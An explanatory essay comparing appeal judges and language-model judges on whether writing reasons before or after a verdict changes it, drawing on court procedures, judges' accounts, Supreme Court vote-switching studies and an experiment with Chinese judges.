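# Whether drafting reasons changes the verdict in judges and language models

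## How judges and language models reach verdicts and write reasons

Appeal judges decide who wins a case and then often publish an opinion, which sets out the facts, the law and the reasons for the outcome. Many judges report that writing the opinion can make them reconsider the decision. Oldfather (2008) explains in *Writing, Cognition, and the Nature of the Judicial Function* that judges say "it won't write" about a result that seemed right until they tried to justify it on paper.

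Developers now use language models as judges to grade answers, to pick the better of two answers and sometimes to decide legal cases. A model used this way is called a model judge. A researcher can make a model judge write its reasons before or after its verdict, and can run the same case hundreds of times each way, which no court could do. Researchers can therefore use model judges to measure whether writing reasons changes the verdict, a question that human judges have mostly answered from memory. However, human judges and models follow different procedures, and the differences affect what the measurements mean.

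The verdict is the outcome chosen, such as who wins, which answer is better, or what score an answer gets. The stated reasons are the written justification for that verdict. The operative grounds are whatever actually caused the verdict, whether or not anyone wrote them down.

### From the briefs to the published opinion

An appeal court reviews a lower court's decision, normally without hearing witnesses. It works mainly from briefs, the written arguments of each side. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the U.S. Virgin Islands, describes its process in unusual detail in its *Internal Operating Procedures* (2018). The clerk generally assigns a case at random to three judges, who get the briefs at least four weeks before they sit. If any of the three wants oral argument, the lawyers appear, usually for 15 minutes a side. The judges then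 meet in private and give their views and votes, the most junior judge first. These votes are tentative, so a judge can still change them.

After the vote, the presiding judge picks a panel member to write the opinion. If the presiding judge is in the minority, the highest-ranking judge in the majority picks. The assigned judge drafts an opinion that follows the panel's decision but may also put forward "any different views reached after subsequent study of the case." The court aims for a draft within 60 days, except in complex cases. The other two judges then have eight days to approve or object, and silence counts as approval. If they propose changes, they must supply wording ready to insert. The draft becomes the proposed opinion of the court once one of them approves it. If both disagree with it, another judge takes over the writing. A judge who wants to dissent, or to agree for different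 reasons, has 45 days to write separately. Every panel member may revise in response to the others before the court files the opinion.

Other courts follow much the same sequence. Judges on the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, generally hold their conference on the day of the argument, and separate opinions from colleagues may lead to further changes in the majority's text (D.C. Circuit, 2025). The U.S. Supreme Court votes within days of the argument. According to the U.S. Courts' *Supreme Court Procedures*, the justices discuss Monday's cases on Wednesday, and those of Tuesday and Wednesday on Friday. The Chief Justice speaks and votes first. The Court calls this vote "preliminary", and a dissent can still become the majority opinion if justices switch sides after reading the drafts.

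In *Working Methods of the UK Supreme Court* (2025), Lord Burrows, a justice of the court, describes a process in which the justices give reasons before the judgment is written. They meet as soon as the hearing closes. Each in turn, starting with the newest, announces a decision and summarises the main reasons for it, normally in five to ten minutes and without interruption. The decision is provisional ("one can of course change one's mind"). Nobody knows before the hearing who will write the judgment, so every justice has to prepare as if they might. A first draft usually takes several weeks, and getting from there to the final text usually takes several months.

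The Pennsylvania Code has rules for judges who change their minds after being assigned to write an opinion. Under *Decisions; Conferences and Assignments of Draft Opinions*, an assigned Commonwealth Court judge may, after further study, draft an opinion that departs from the conference decision. An assigned state Supreme Court justice who abandons the majority's view must circulate a draft opinion or proposed order and explain the change.

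These rules establish that drafting can change a verdict, but they do not isolate writing as the cause. The author of an opinion also rereads the record, looks up cases and thinks for longer than the conference allows, and any of this might have changed the vote without any writing. The other judges mostly read, so if one of them switches after seeing a draft, someone else's writing changed that vote. The judges have also done some reasoning before the tentative vote, since they have read the briefs, questioned the lawyers and, in London, given their reasons aloud. They have not yet tried to write a justification that will withstand scrutiny when published.

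### How a model judge produces a verdict

A model judge starts from a prompt containing the instructions, the material to judge and usually some criteria. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) sorts set-ups by their input and output. The input may be one answer, a pair or a longer list. The output may be a ranking, a selection of the best or, most commonly, a score.

The model then writes its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, repeating until the response is complete. Each token can therefore depend only on the text before it. In an ordinary run, the model also cannot delete what it has written. It can write that the other answer is better, but the sentence it contradicted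 stays in the text and can still influence what follows.

The verdict is a few of these tokens. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reproduces a prompt that requires the model to give an explanation and then put the letter of the best answer in double square brackets. A program uses the brackets to find the letter and records it, whatever the rest of the response says.

Because of this one-way dependence, the order of the reasoning and the verdict matters. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) compares two ways of asking a model whether an answer to a question is correct. In the direct version, the model must immediately reply with a single yes or no. In the other version, it first writes up to 256 tokens of step-by-step reasoning. The software adds that reasoning to the conversation and then asks for a yes or no, so the model gives its verdict with the reasoning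 included in its input.

Because a language model generates text one token at a time, only reasons written before the verdict can affect it, and they may not affect it much. The original question is still in the text, and it alone may make "yes" so likely that no plausible reasoning would change the verdict.

### Three ways to order the writing and the deciding

In a reason-first arrangement, the reasons come before any verdict. This is the usual set-up for model judges. One sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has a line for reasoning followed by a line for a score from 1 to 10. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a written critique followed by a true-or-false verdict as a common set-up for tasks with no single right answer.

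In a verdict-first arrangement, the judge or model settles on a verdict and then gives reasons for it. Zhang and colleagues also test this order, along with a version in which the model gives a verdict and no critique. The version without a critique is a useful baseline, and some evaluators use it in practice. For example, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) includes a prompt that requires a whole number from 0 to 9 and nothing else. Developers have trained reasoning models to write a long working text before the visible answer, so when a prompt calls for the verdict first, the verdict comes first only in the part that the user sees.

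In draft-and-revise, a judge or model reaches a provisional verdict, writes reasons, and can then change the verdict. Appeal judges normally work this way. A model can too if the researcher asks it for a verdict, then reasons, then the verdict again. But most tests of model judges compare reason-first with verdict-first.

That mismatch limits what we can learn about courts from the model tests. When a reason-first model reaches a different verdict from a verdict-first model, it has no earlier commitment to abandon. A judge who gives up on a draft, however, has already told colleagues which side should win, and has perhaps spent weeks trying to justify that result. That commitment could make the judge slower to notice that the argument fails. Oldfather raises a related worry, that someone who commits to one line of analysis in writing may become blind to the alternatives. But a specific result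 also gives the drafter something definite to test, while a reason-first writer may never try to defend the option that looked best at the start.

The arrangements also differ in how researchers can measure the effect of writing. In draft-and-revise, the same judge votes before and after writing in the same case, so anyone with access to both votes can count the changes. In the other two, a researcher has to compare separate runs or separate groups of people, and can measure the effect only as a difference between averages.

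### Three questions about the same opinion

People who say that writing is good for judging often conflate three claims: that writing changes the verdict, that it improves the verdict, and that the stated reasons are the actual basis for the verdict. An invented case shows how some of these claims can be true while others are false.

A lease allows a tenant to withhold rent if she has reported a defect "in writing". The tenant reported a dead boiler by text message and stopped paying. The trial court ruled for the landlord. On appeal, Judge Marsh tentatively votes for the tenant and is assigned to write the opinion. While drafting it, she finds that she cannot get around an earlier decision, binding on her court, which held that a text message is not "writing" in a lease. She changes her vote, and the landlord wins.

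Here drafting the opinion changed Marsh's verdict, and the opinion gives the reason she changed her mind, which was the earlier decision. The new verdict is better if that decision is still good law. But suppose the legislature has since passed a statute that treats text messages as writing, and neither side's lawyers mentioned it. Then Marsh's first vote was right, and careful drafting led her away from it. Her opinion would still be an honest account of why she ruled as she did.

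Suppose instead that Marsh favoured the landlord from the start, because she once let a flat to someone who stopped paying. She looks for support, finds the same earlier decision and easily writes an opinion around it. Writing the opinion doesn't change her verdict. If the earlier decision is good law, the verdict is correct, but the stated reasons are a rationalisation, meaning she fitted them to a verdict she had already reached on other grounds. The published opinion could be word for word the same as the one she wrote after changing her mind.

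Nobody can tell what caused a verdict just by reading the opinion, however good it is, whether the judge is a person or a model. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) includes a test of the reasons a model judge gives for choosing one answer over another. The test covers only cases in which the model chose correctly, and reasons pass if they identify a specific, substantive difference between the answers, such as a factual error in the rejected one. Calling an answer "more accurate" without giving particulars fails. Zhang and colleagues use a separate model to check whether each critique logically supports its verdict. Both tests catch bad reasons, but Marsh's rationalisation would pass them, since it was specific and supported the result. To find the grounds that actually produced a verdict, a researcher has to change the reasons, the order of the answers, or a detail of the case and see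 whether the verdict changes, or else examine the model's internal workings.

### What counts as a better verdict

In the boiler case, "better" meant correct in law. Most lawyers would choose that measure, but it is often hard to apply because many appeals concern points on which competent lawyers disagree. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing a case with a clear legal answer, though the results may not apply to hard cases.

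A common substitute is agreement with experts or a stand-in for them. For example, Zhang and colleagues report the "accuracy" of model judges that check medical and scientific answers against set criteria, and their answer key is the majority vote of three stronger models. A high score means that a weaker model agrees with stronger ones. This is useful to know, but if the stronger models share a mistake, a judge that avoids it is marked wrong.

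Measuring a judge's consistency does not require an answer key. Zhang and colleagues give the same judge each item five times and compare the verdicts in all ten possible pairs. If four verdicts are "true" and one is "false", six of the ten pairs agree, for a score of 60%. A judge whose verdict is always "true" would score 100%, so consistency means little without some evidence that the verdicts are also right.

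Another measure is whether irrelevant factors influence the verdict. The researcher changes something that should make no difference and checks whether the verdict changes. This might be a party's nationality for a human judge, while for a model judge it is often the order of the two answers, because swapping them can change which one wins, as Li and colleagues note. A common remedy is to run the comparison in both orders and record a tie if the results conflict. However, it is not always obvious which factors are irrelevant. Zhang and colleagues also tell their judges to be strict, neutral or lenient, and count it as a strength if the verdict stays the same, but an instruction to be strict might reasonably change the verdict on a borderline answer.

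Studies use different measures or mixes of measures, and one measure can improve while another worsens within the same experiment. When Zhang and colleagues replaced true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10, one of their two judges, GPT-OSS-20B, became less accurate in all four settings. Across both judges, the ratings were more repeatable than the true-or-false verdicts in seven of eight settings, so GPT-OSS-20B became more repeatable but less accurate in at least three of its four.

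## What judges report about drafting, and how often votes change

In a 1981 review of two books about appeal courts, Alvin Rubin, a judge on the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the southern United States, described how a judge can change a decision while drafting the opinion, an experience he thought most judges had had. The judge reads the briefs, studies the record, decides to affirm or reverse the lower court, and begins an opinion to that effect. The judge cannot get it into "acceptable professional form" and starts again. The second draft reaches the opposite result and meets the judge's standards. By then the result that the judge first rejected looks correct. The other members of the panel, who had also been ready to decide the case the original way, accept the new draft, and it becomes the opinion of the court.

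Rubin concluded that "the discipline of opinion writing does affect the result." He compared writing an opinion to running an experiment. A scientist can test a hypothesis and let others repeat the test, but a judge can only try to explain the decision in a way that respected colleagues will accept. On this view, if the draft fails, the tentative vote has failed its test. But the judge in the story finds the second result convincing only after building a case for it, and people can talk themselves into things that way. With more effort, the judge might have made the first draft work too.

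Frank Coffin, a judge on the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of New England and Puerto Rico, made notes for about fifteen years on how he decided cases before publishing *The Ways of a Judge* (1980). Lipez (2009), in *The Ways of a Judge and On Appeal*, quotes his description of a hard case at length. The appealing side's good brief seems reasonable, but then the other side's good brief seems unanswerable. A talk with the law clerks, the lawyers who help a judge with research and drafting, raises doubts. Oral argument may remove the doubts and create a new leaning, which the judges' conference may upset in turn. Research and writing then turn up problems that make the panel's tentative vote look wrong. Finally, the draft circulates, and the other judges' reactions can change "the thrust, the rationale, or even the result." Coffin allowed for "as many as seven turns in the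 road." Drafting plays a part only in the last few, so the judge may have changed direction several times before writing anything.

Patricia Wald, chief judge of the D.C. Circuit from 1986 to 1991, argued in *The Rhetoric of Results and the Results of Rhetoric* (1995) that even when a panel has agreed on a result, the true test comes when the assigned judge "reasons it out on paper." As she writes, the judge is reminded that she will have to answer for the opinion's logic and its effect on the wider law. Wald wrote that judges agonise over their published opinions, sometimes for months. In her experience, it was "not so unusual" for a judge to change the intended rationale or result midway because "it just won't write." She thought that unpublished decisions, which judges often write in hours, invite much less self-doubt.

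Oldfather collects similar remarks. Richard Posner, then a judge on the Seventh Circuit, wrote in 1995 that reasoning that seemed sound in the head may look half-baked on paper, partly because rereading a draft makes the writer wonder how an audience would react. He also thought that writing draws on the unconscious, and that many writers have only a general sense of what they will say until they begin. Thomas Baker, a law professor, explained in 1993 that "it won't write that way" means a tentative vote will not survive "record reading, legal research, and opinion drafting." The Federal Judicial Center, the education and research agency of the federal courts, tells judges in its opinion-writing manual that "in the writing lies the test of the thinking."

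These writers agree that drafting matters, but they explain it differently, and some of their explanations have little to do with writing itself. Baker's explanation includes the rereading and research that accompany drafting. Wald's depends on the judge expecting to answer for the opinion, so it should also apply to a judge who has to defend a decision aloud. The detachment Posner describes could come from reading a clerk's draft. Only his remark about the unconscious requires judges to do the writing themselves, and he says that a judge who doesn't write loses the benefit.

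### What a judge changes when a draft fails

Rubin's judge changes the winner, but a judge can also keep the winner and change the reasons. Suppose Judge Marsh's draft for the tenant in the boiler case had stalled on the earlier decision about text messages. She might then have noticed that the landlord had for years accepted the tenant's texts as proper notice, and kept her vote for the tenant on that ground.

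Wald and Coffin both seem to find a change in who wins more surprising than other changes. Wald writes that judges modulate, transfer "or even switch" what they had intended, and Coffin also puts "even" before "the result." So when Wald calls such changes "not so unusual," she is referring to all of these kinds of change together, and changes of verdict may be a small part of them.

A judge may also rewrite an opinion she can justify if her colleagues won't sign it. Wald explains that when two rationales would support the same result, the writer takes the one that can get a majority, even if she prefers the other. If the panel agrees on most issues but not all, the writer usually looks for a rationale that avoids the disputed issue, or covers it with a phrase saying that other arguments don't merit discussion. The published opinion is then narrower than the one she would have written alone.

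Judges bargain over votes in the same way. In a close case, a judge who was going to dissent may accept a result she dislikes if the opinion leaves out a legal doctrine she dislikes even more. Negotiating over the draft has then changed her vote, but she may still think the wrong side won. Wald says that appeal judges can't follow the ideal in which a judge begins with only a "tentative tilt" and lets the argument lead her to a conclusion. In nearly all cases, Wald says, the judge shapes her material and picks her rhetoric "to foreshadow the result."

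*Communicating Disagreement Behind the Bench* (Cohn Jubelirer, 2019) describes how another judge sometimes takes over an opinion on Pennsylvania's Commonwealth Court, where Cohn Jubelirer is a judge. A panel member's draft goes to all the court's commissioned judges, nine when the court is full, including those who did not sit on the case. If four of them disagree with it, the author cannot file it until the whole court has met to discuss it. The author may then file the opinion as it stands or withdraw it for rewriting, another panel member may take over, or the case may go to a larger bench. When a dissenter takes over, custom allows the new author to reuse any of the old majority's text. Long passages, presumably those on the facts and the settled law, can therefore remain even when the winning side changes.

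### Judges who think the result comes first

Other judges have said they write opinions to support a result they already feel sure of. Joseph Hutcheson, a federal trial judge in Texas, wrote in *The Judgment Intuitive* (1929) that after going through all the material he would brood over a case and wait for a hunch. Afterwards, the judge picked out rules and categories that would justify the hunch to himself and his critics. Jerome Frank, a lawyer who later became a federal appeals judge, took up the idea in *Law and the Modern Mind* (1930), arguing that judges, like other people, usually start from a conclusion and then look for premises to support it.

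Frank's and Hutcheson's accounts are closer to Rubin's than they first appear. Frank added that a person who can't find acceptable premises for a conclusion will normally drop it and look for another, which is nearly what Rubin says happens to judges. Hutcheson's judge studies the case before the hunch arrives and cares whether the opinion will satisfy critics, so he too could find that he can't write an opinion supporting his hunch. The disagreement is about how often judges fail to find supporting reasons. If a competent judge can almost always find some, writing seldom changes a verdict, and many opinions are rationalisations.

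Posner's later work suggests that in hard cases, a judge looking for reasons to support an outcome will rarely fail to find them. In *Judicial Opinions and Appellate Advocacy in Federal Courts*, Posner (2013) says that most federal appeals have a straightforward legal answer and that judges usually give it. But he considers a substantial fraction of the civil cases that lawyers argue before his court, and a smaller fraction of the criminal ones, difficult in the sense that a mainstream judge could write "a respectable opinion defending either outcome." Since being able to write the opinion doesn't settle these cases, the kind of judge Posner admires decides them largely by considering the purpose of the rule and the likely consequences of each outcome.

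This doesn't contradict what Posner wrote in 1995, because a judge can see on paper that an argument is half-baked and then find a better one for the same side. But together his two observations limit the cases in which drafting could change the verdict. In an easy case, the tentative vote is probably right. In a case that could respectably go either way, a failed draft is more likely to change the rationale than the winner. The remaining cases are those in which the law favours one side but the judges missed this at conference, perhaps because the decisive precedent or fact was hard to find in the record, and nobody knows how common these are.

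In reply to the legal realists, Frank's school of thought, Rubin granted that judges' political views matter in cases about sex discrimination or the exclusion of evidence from criminal trials. But having watched himself decide cases, he found it hard to accept that doctrine and craftsmanship were all delusion or charade. He also argued that because three judges have to join a decision, they could not base it on hidden motives unless they agreed, at least tacitly or unconsciously, to conceal them. But an unconscious agreement is easy to reach, since three judges from similar backgrounds may share a leaning that none of them has noticed. Judges with different motives can also sign the same opinion.

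Private records offer some better evidence that legal reasons affect judges' decisions. *Behind the Velvet Curtain* (Black and Johnson, 2018) cites research by Jack Knight and Lee Epstein, who read Justice William Brennan's notes of Supreme Court conferences in nine cases and found that 83% of the justices' comments mentioned precedent. No outsider was in the room, so the justices were not citing precedent for the public and evidently thought it might persuade one another. However, the sample is small, and a justice can use precedent to persuade colleagues of a conclusion reached on other grounds.

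The testimony on both sides has the same weakness, because it relies on judges to observe their own minds. Coffin, who tried harder than most, thought a judge would need psychiatric training to describe deciding a case with full candour. Cohn Jubelirer acknowledges the general caution that judges' reports about themselves may not be true. Judges also have reasons to prefer one story. According to Posner, they like to say that they merely apply the law, because this deflects criticism from people who dislike the result. Columbia Law School's *Posner On How Judges Think* reports that he made the same point in a talk about his book, adding that every decision makes one side sad. A story in which the judge wanted one result but the law compelled another flatters the profession in the same way. Hutcheson's hunch is no easier to verify, and it may appeal to a judge who wants to seem frank.

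We also can't tell from these stories how often drafting changes a verdict. A judge who remembers three decisions they couldn't justify in writing has probably not counted the hundreds of opinions they wrote without that problem.

### Counting changed votes

To count changes, researchers need the tentative votes, which courts keep secret. Only the justices attend the Supreme Court's conferences. But many justices recorded the votes in docket books, and some took notes of what their colleagues said. The entries range from a bare tally to a near-transcript. Scholars can compare these records with the published decisions once a justice's papers become available, often decades later.

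J. Woodford Howard began the modern debate over vote fluidity, meaning justices changing their votes between conference and the published decision, with *On the Fluidity of Judicial Choice* in 1968. He offered several explanations for the changes, including strategy, pressure within a small group, and a "freshman effect" on justices new to the Court. Saul Brenner re-examined the subject in 1980 and again in 1982, when he covered 1956 to 1967. Political scientists cared about fluidity because it seemed to conflict with the attitudinal model, which holds that justices vote according to their personal policy preferences. Those preferences should not change much in the few months between conference and publication. Hagle and Spaeth (1991), in *Voting Fluidity and the Attitudinal Model of Supreme Court Decision Making*, found it surprising that nobody had measured how serious the conflict was.

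The most useful figures come from the US Supreme Court under Warren Burger, Chief Justice from 1969 to 1986. Forrest Maltzman and Paul Wahlbeck, as cited by Black and Johnson, found that at least one justice changed position between the conference and the decision in 36.6% of cases, and that individual justices switched 7.5% of the time.

The two figures together show that switches came in clusters. If nine justices each switch 7.5% of the time, there should be about 0.7 switches per case on average (assuming nine votes in every case, which is roughly right). If switches were independent, about half of all cases would have at least one. The actual share was much lower, and the cases that had any averaged nearly two. Clusters would appear if a persuasive draft moved several justices at once, as in Rubin's story, if several dissenters gave up together, or if switches happened more often in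 difficult cases.

A switched vote also doesn't always change the verdict. If a justice who lost 7–2 at conference joins the majority, the decision becomes 8–1 and the same party wins, but a single switch can change the winner in a 5–4 case. The 36.6% figure is the share of cases in which at least one justice switched votes. The share in which the winner changed must be lower, because many switches only make a majority larger or smaller.

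Historians have found many vote changes of this harmless kind in older docket books. Cushman (2016), in *Vote Fluidity on the Hughes Court*, used the surviving books to examine 62 major decisions from the 1934 to 1936 terms, when the Court was fighting over President Roosevelt's New Deal. He found that the justices often changed position after the conference. Justices who had served on earlier Courts had absorbed a norm that those who lost the conference vote should go along with the majority. James McReynolds and Pierce Butler, two conservatives with a reputation for stubbornness, did so most often in these cases. Cushman's *Inside the Taft Court*, on the Court of the 1920s, cites research showing that much of the Court's consensus throughout its history arose in this way. Cushman's *The Hughes Court Docket Books* covers the terms from 1937 to 1940 and again finds previously unknown changes.

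A justice who lost the vote and then kept quiet may never have tried to write an opinion, so his switch is not evidence that he tried and found it couldn't be written. If this was the typical switch in the 1930s, a high rate of vote fluidity reflects etiquette on the Court more than the effects of drafting. Cushman also found little support in the records for a popular story that Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes frequently changed his own vote to turn 5–4 decisions into more respectable 6–3 ones. That is a reason to be careful with other explanations of why judges switch, including the judges' own.

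Vote counts miss some changes as well. A docket book usually records whether each justice wanted to affirm or reverse, so it does not show when a justice favours the same party for a different reason than before. Black and Johnson give the example of *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), in which the Court held that only the President can recognise foreign states. Justice Stephen Breyer supported the outcome but thought that courts should not decide the question. A docket sheet would probably just show him voting to affirm, along with justices who fully accepted the majority's reasons. Such a record would not show most of the changes Wald describes.

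Conference notes are more informative, but they stop before drafting begins. Black and Johnson reproduce the notes that Justice Harry Blackmun took on *Texas v. Johnson* (1989), about a man convicted of burning an American flag. By their reading of Blackmun's shorthand, Sandra Day O'Connor called the case unpleasant but voted for the defendant, saying that the Court had never approved offensiveness to others as a standard. She later joined the dissent, which would have upheld the conviction. If they read the notes correctly, she changed sides even though she had given her colleagues a legal reason for her first vote. The notes don't show whether a draft, a conversation or further thought changed her mind.

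Other appeal courts provide much less data on how often votes change. According to Cohn Jubelirer, judges on the Commonwealth Court expect colleagues to change their votes if a comment on a draft persuades them, and nobody loses face by doing so. She doesn't say how often this happens. Her data cover 304 workers' compensation opinions from 2007, six of them by the larger bench. Three of those six cases began with a panel, which on this court usually means that the panel and the other judges disagreed. An experienced litigant might guess from the court's orders that they had disagreed, but could not tell whether the original majority or the original dissent had won.

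Published dissents don't show how often judges change their tentative votes. In the three large federal circuits that Howard studied, Rubin notes, the average dissent rate was about 4%, ranging from 1.4% on the Fifth Circuit to 9.8% on the D.C. Circuit. Judges on such courts could have agreed nearly always from the start, or they could have argued hard over drafts and then settled. Cohn Jubelirer favours deliberation as the explanation for her own court, where judges disagree freely in private but dissent in public no more than judges elsewhere. She also reports the opposite view from a 2013 book by Epstein, William Landes and Posner, who think that judges mostly go along with the majority because dissenting takes effort and annoys colleagues. They also think a judge may fear losing face by changing even a tentative vote. If they are right, judges will sometimes keep a vote after the draft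 has given them good reason to change it.

### Why Maltzman and Wahlbeck credit strategy

Maltzman and Wahlbeck (1996), in *Strategic Policy Considerations and Voting Fluidity on the Burger Court*, counted the switches and tried to explain them. A justice might switch strategically, to bring the Court's final policy closer to the one that justice wants, or might have been unsure about the issues at conference. The chief justice might switch to protect the powers of the office, which include choosing who writes the opinion when the chief is in the majority. Other institutional pressures, such as pressure to agree, might also lead justices to switch.

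They compared these explanations with a logistic regression, a standard method for outcomes that either happen or don't. If *p* is the probability that a justice switches, the model has the form

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is a measurable feature of the justice or the case, and the computer calculates the values of *b* that best fit the votes. A positive *b* means that switches become more likely as the feature increases, with the other features in the model held constant. In an invented example, a justice has a 7.5% chance of switching, or odds of about 0.08 to 1. If a feature doubles the odds to about 0.16 to 1, the chance rises to 14%. By comparing many votes this way, a researcher can separate the influence of the justice's politics, for example, from that of the case's difficulty.

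Maltzman and Wahlbeck concluded that the switches came primarily from strategic policy considerations, and only in limited instances from uncertainty or institutional pressure. This counts against the idea that drafting corrects mistakes. A judge who switches because they can't write a convincing opinion for their original vote was presumably less sure of the law than they had thought, and uncertainty explained few of the switches.

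However, researchers can't measure strategy directly, so they have to infer it from things like how closely a justice's usual politics match those of the colleagues on each side. Suppose a moderate conservative votes with the conservatives at conference and later joins a liberal opinion. She may have joined in order to soften the opinion, or she may have read the draft and found it convincing, which is more likely for a moderate than for someone at the far end of the Court. In either case, justices would tend to move towards colleagues with similar views. The regression can therefore show that politics predicts switching, but not whether the justice was bargaining or persuaded.

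A strategic switch can also depend on what the draft opinion says. At conference the justices vote on who should win before they know exactly what rule the opinion will lay down. A justice who wanted a narrow ruling may leave the majority if the draft turns out to be broad. The draft has then changed a reader's vote, even though its author had no trouble writing it. Maltzman and Wahlbeck say that the final votes reflect "the politics of opinion writing."

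The tentative vote may not have been sincere. Chief Justice Burger had a reputation for voting with the majority at conference so that he could choose who wrote the opinion. If he later left that majority, the docket books would show a switch, although he may never have changed his mind.

### Blackmun, Kennedy and Roberts change sides

In a few cases, the records are detailed enough to trace the switch step by step. In *Garcia v. San Antonio Metropolitan Transit Authority*, the Court had to decide whether federal minimum-wage and overtime rules applied to a city's bus system. It had held in 1976 that Congress could not impose those rules on states and cities in areas of "traditional governmental functions," and Blackmun had cast the fifth vote for that decision. After the argument in March 1984, he voted with a 5–4 majority to protect the bus system from the federal rules, and Burger assigned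 him the opinion.

In June, Blackmun circulated a draft that reached the opposite result. The Court held the case over and asked the lawyers to argue whether the 1976 decision should stand. In February 1985 it overruled that decision, 5–4, in an opinion by Blackmun. His main argument was that nobody had found a workable way to tell which functions were traditional. Lower courts had protected a state's licensing of drivers, for example, but not its regulation of traffic. An opinion for the bus system would have needed a test that protected buses, and Blackmun had apparently failed to find one.

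The justice seems to have changed his mind while writing. Bargaining is an unlikely explanation, since his draft gave the other side everything it wanted and more. But in working on the opinion he spent months reading how lower courts had applied the 1976 rule, and the reading alone might have persuaded him. He had also joined the 1976 majority hesitantly, so he was easier to persuade than most of his colleagues.

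Justice Anthony Kennedy changed his vote in *Lee v. Weisman* (1992) while drafting the Court's opinion. A public school in Providence, Rhode Island, had invited a rabbi to say prayers at a graduation ceremony, and a student's father objected. The lower courts ruled against the school. After the argument in November 1991, five justices voted to reverse and allow the prayers, and Chief Justice William Rehnquist assigned the opinion to Kennedy. In March, Kennedy wrote to Justice Harry Blackmun that after writing to reverse, "my draft looked quite wrong," and that he had rewritten it in favour of the student. The note is in Blackmun's papers. In June, the Court ruled 5–4 against the school in an opinion by Kennedy.

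That is close to Rubin's account, including the finished draft for a result the judge then abandoned. Kennedy had argued in an earlier case that the government goes too far when it coerces people to take part in religion. To allow the prayers under that test, he would have had to explain why a teenager at her own graduation was free to ignore them. In his published opinion, he wrote that she was not. He probably found that explanation hard to write, though his note to Blackmun doesn't show which passage went wrong.

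In Rubin's story his colleagues accept the new opinion, but in both of these cases none of the four justices who had voted with Blackmun or Kennedy at conference followed him. Whatever he discovered while drafting did not convince them. In each case four justices joined a dissent defending much the same result as the original opinion, which makes it harder to argue that the original could not be written.

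Both men also held the deciding vote and wrote the opinion. Whoever assigns the opinion in a close case may choose the least committed member of the majority, hoping that writing it will keep that person's vote. Authors might then switch more often than their colleagues even if writing had no effect, because they were less committed from the start. A fair test would compare authors with equally hesitant justices who only read the drafts.

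We know much less about Chief Justice John Roberts in *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), in which the Court upheld most of President Obama's health care law. Black and Johnson retell an account by the reporter Jan Crawford, published days after the decision and citing two knowledgeable sources. In her account, Roberts and the other conservatives were ready at the conference to strike down the individual mandate, the requirement that most people have health insurance, but Roberts later switched and joined the liberals in upholding it on narrow grounds. The published opinion treats the penalty for going without insurance as a tax, which Congress may impose.

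Roberts may have found that he couldn't justify striking down the mandate when he tried to write the opinion. He may equally have worried about the Court's standing if five conservatives struck down a president's main achievement in an election year. There are also signs of negotiation. Crawford reported that the conservatives spent about a month trying to win him back. The journalist Joan Biskupic later reported that Breyer and Elena Kagan changed their votes on another part of the law, an expansion of the Medicaid health programme for people on low incomes, and joined Roberts in limiting it. These accounts depend on what insiders chose to tell reporters. The justices' own notes of the conference are still private, and they might show only that Roberts first voted the other way.

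## Experiments in which judges wrote reasons before or after deciding

Justice Kennedy had both drafted an opinion and spent months reading and thinking by the time he rewrote it in the graduation prayer case, so nobody can tell which changed his mind. An experimenter can separate the two effects by giving many judges the same case and randomly choosing which of them write reasons before voting. Liu (2016) did this with working judges from the Chinese province of Zhejiang in *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Chicago.

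### The motorcycle case

The judges were taking a course at a judges' college in Hangzhou. Most came from local courts, and their average age was 32. They read a case in which a poor man hit another man with his motorcycle while rushing his wife to hospital after her waters had broken. The victim spent 56 days in hospital and lost far more income than the rider could easily repay. By Liu's account, the law required the rider to pay all of it. The judges could order full compensation or reduce the amount.

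The verdict-first judges decided on one web page and gave their reasons on the next. The reason-first judges had to finish their reasons before they could open the decision page. Of the 44 verdict-first judges, 14 (32%) awarded full compensation, compared with 24 of the 37 reason-first judges (65%). The reason-first judges also awarded more on average, about 183,000 yuan against 138,000. If the order made no difference, a gap in verdicts this large would occur by chance about three times in a thousand. But with so few judges the size of the effect is very uncertain, and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 54 percentage points.

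Both groups wrote reasons, one before deciding and the other after, but this difference in order led to others. The reason-first judges had to work on the case for longer before deciding. They also knew they were putting their reasoning on record, while the verdict-first judges may not have known they would have to give reasons. Appeal judges who vote at conference know that someone will have to write an opinion, so the order of voting and drafting could matter less in a real court.

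At the end, Liu asked the judges how confident they were in their decisions. The verdict-first judges averaged 69% and the reason-first judges 56%. Liu thinks the verdict-first judges had talked themselves into their verdicts by writing a defence of them, as Rubin's judge may have done with the second draft. Another possible explanation is that the reason-first judges had noticed more of the difficulties. The dissertation gives exactly the same average and standard error for the reason-first judges as for 40 judges in a different experiment, so one of the two sets of figures may be a copying mistake.

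That experiment was one of three others that Liu ran on what he calls formality. In another, a man left money to his mistress instead of the wife who had nursed him, and the wife challenged the will. Before deciding, some of the judges had to explain a notoriously difficult principle of German property law unrelated to the case. Of these judges, 27 of 40 upheld the gift, compared with 17 of the 37 who went straight to the decision. The difference just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. If it is real, writing about law can move judges towards the formal rule even when they write no reasons for their decision. Some of the effect in the motorcycle case might then come from getting into a legal frame of mind rather than from finding out which arguments work on paper.

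Liu also told some judges that law students at Peking University would discuss their decisions and reasoning. Those judges reached much the same verdicts as judges who heard nothing about an audience. Since Liu had promised the judges anonymity, this is only weak evidence against Wald's view that judges take more care because they will have to answer for the opinion.

### Whether the rule-following judges judged better

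Liu treats full compensation as the legally correct result, but he calls all these cases close. If the law was clear, 30 of the 44 verdict-first judges got it wrong. It seems more likely that many of them thought they had some discretion and used it. In that case, the reason-first judges followed the rule more often but did not necessarily judge better.

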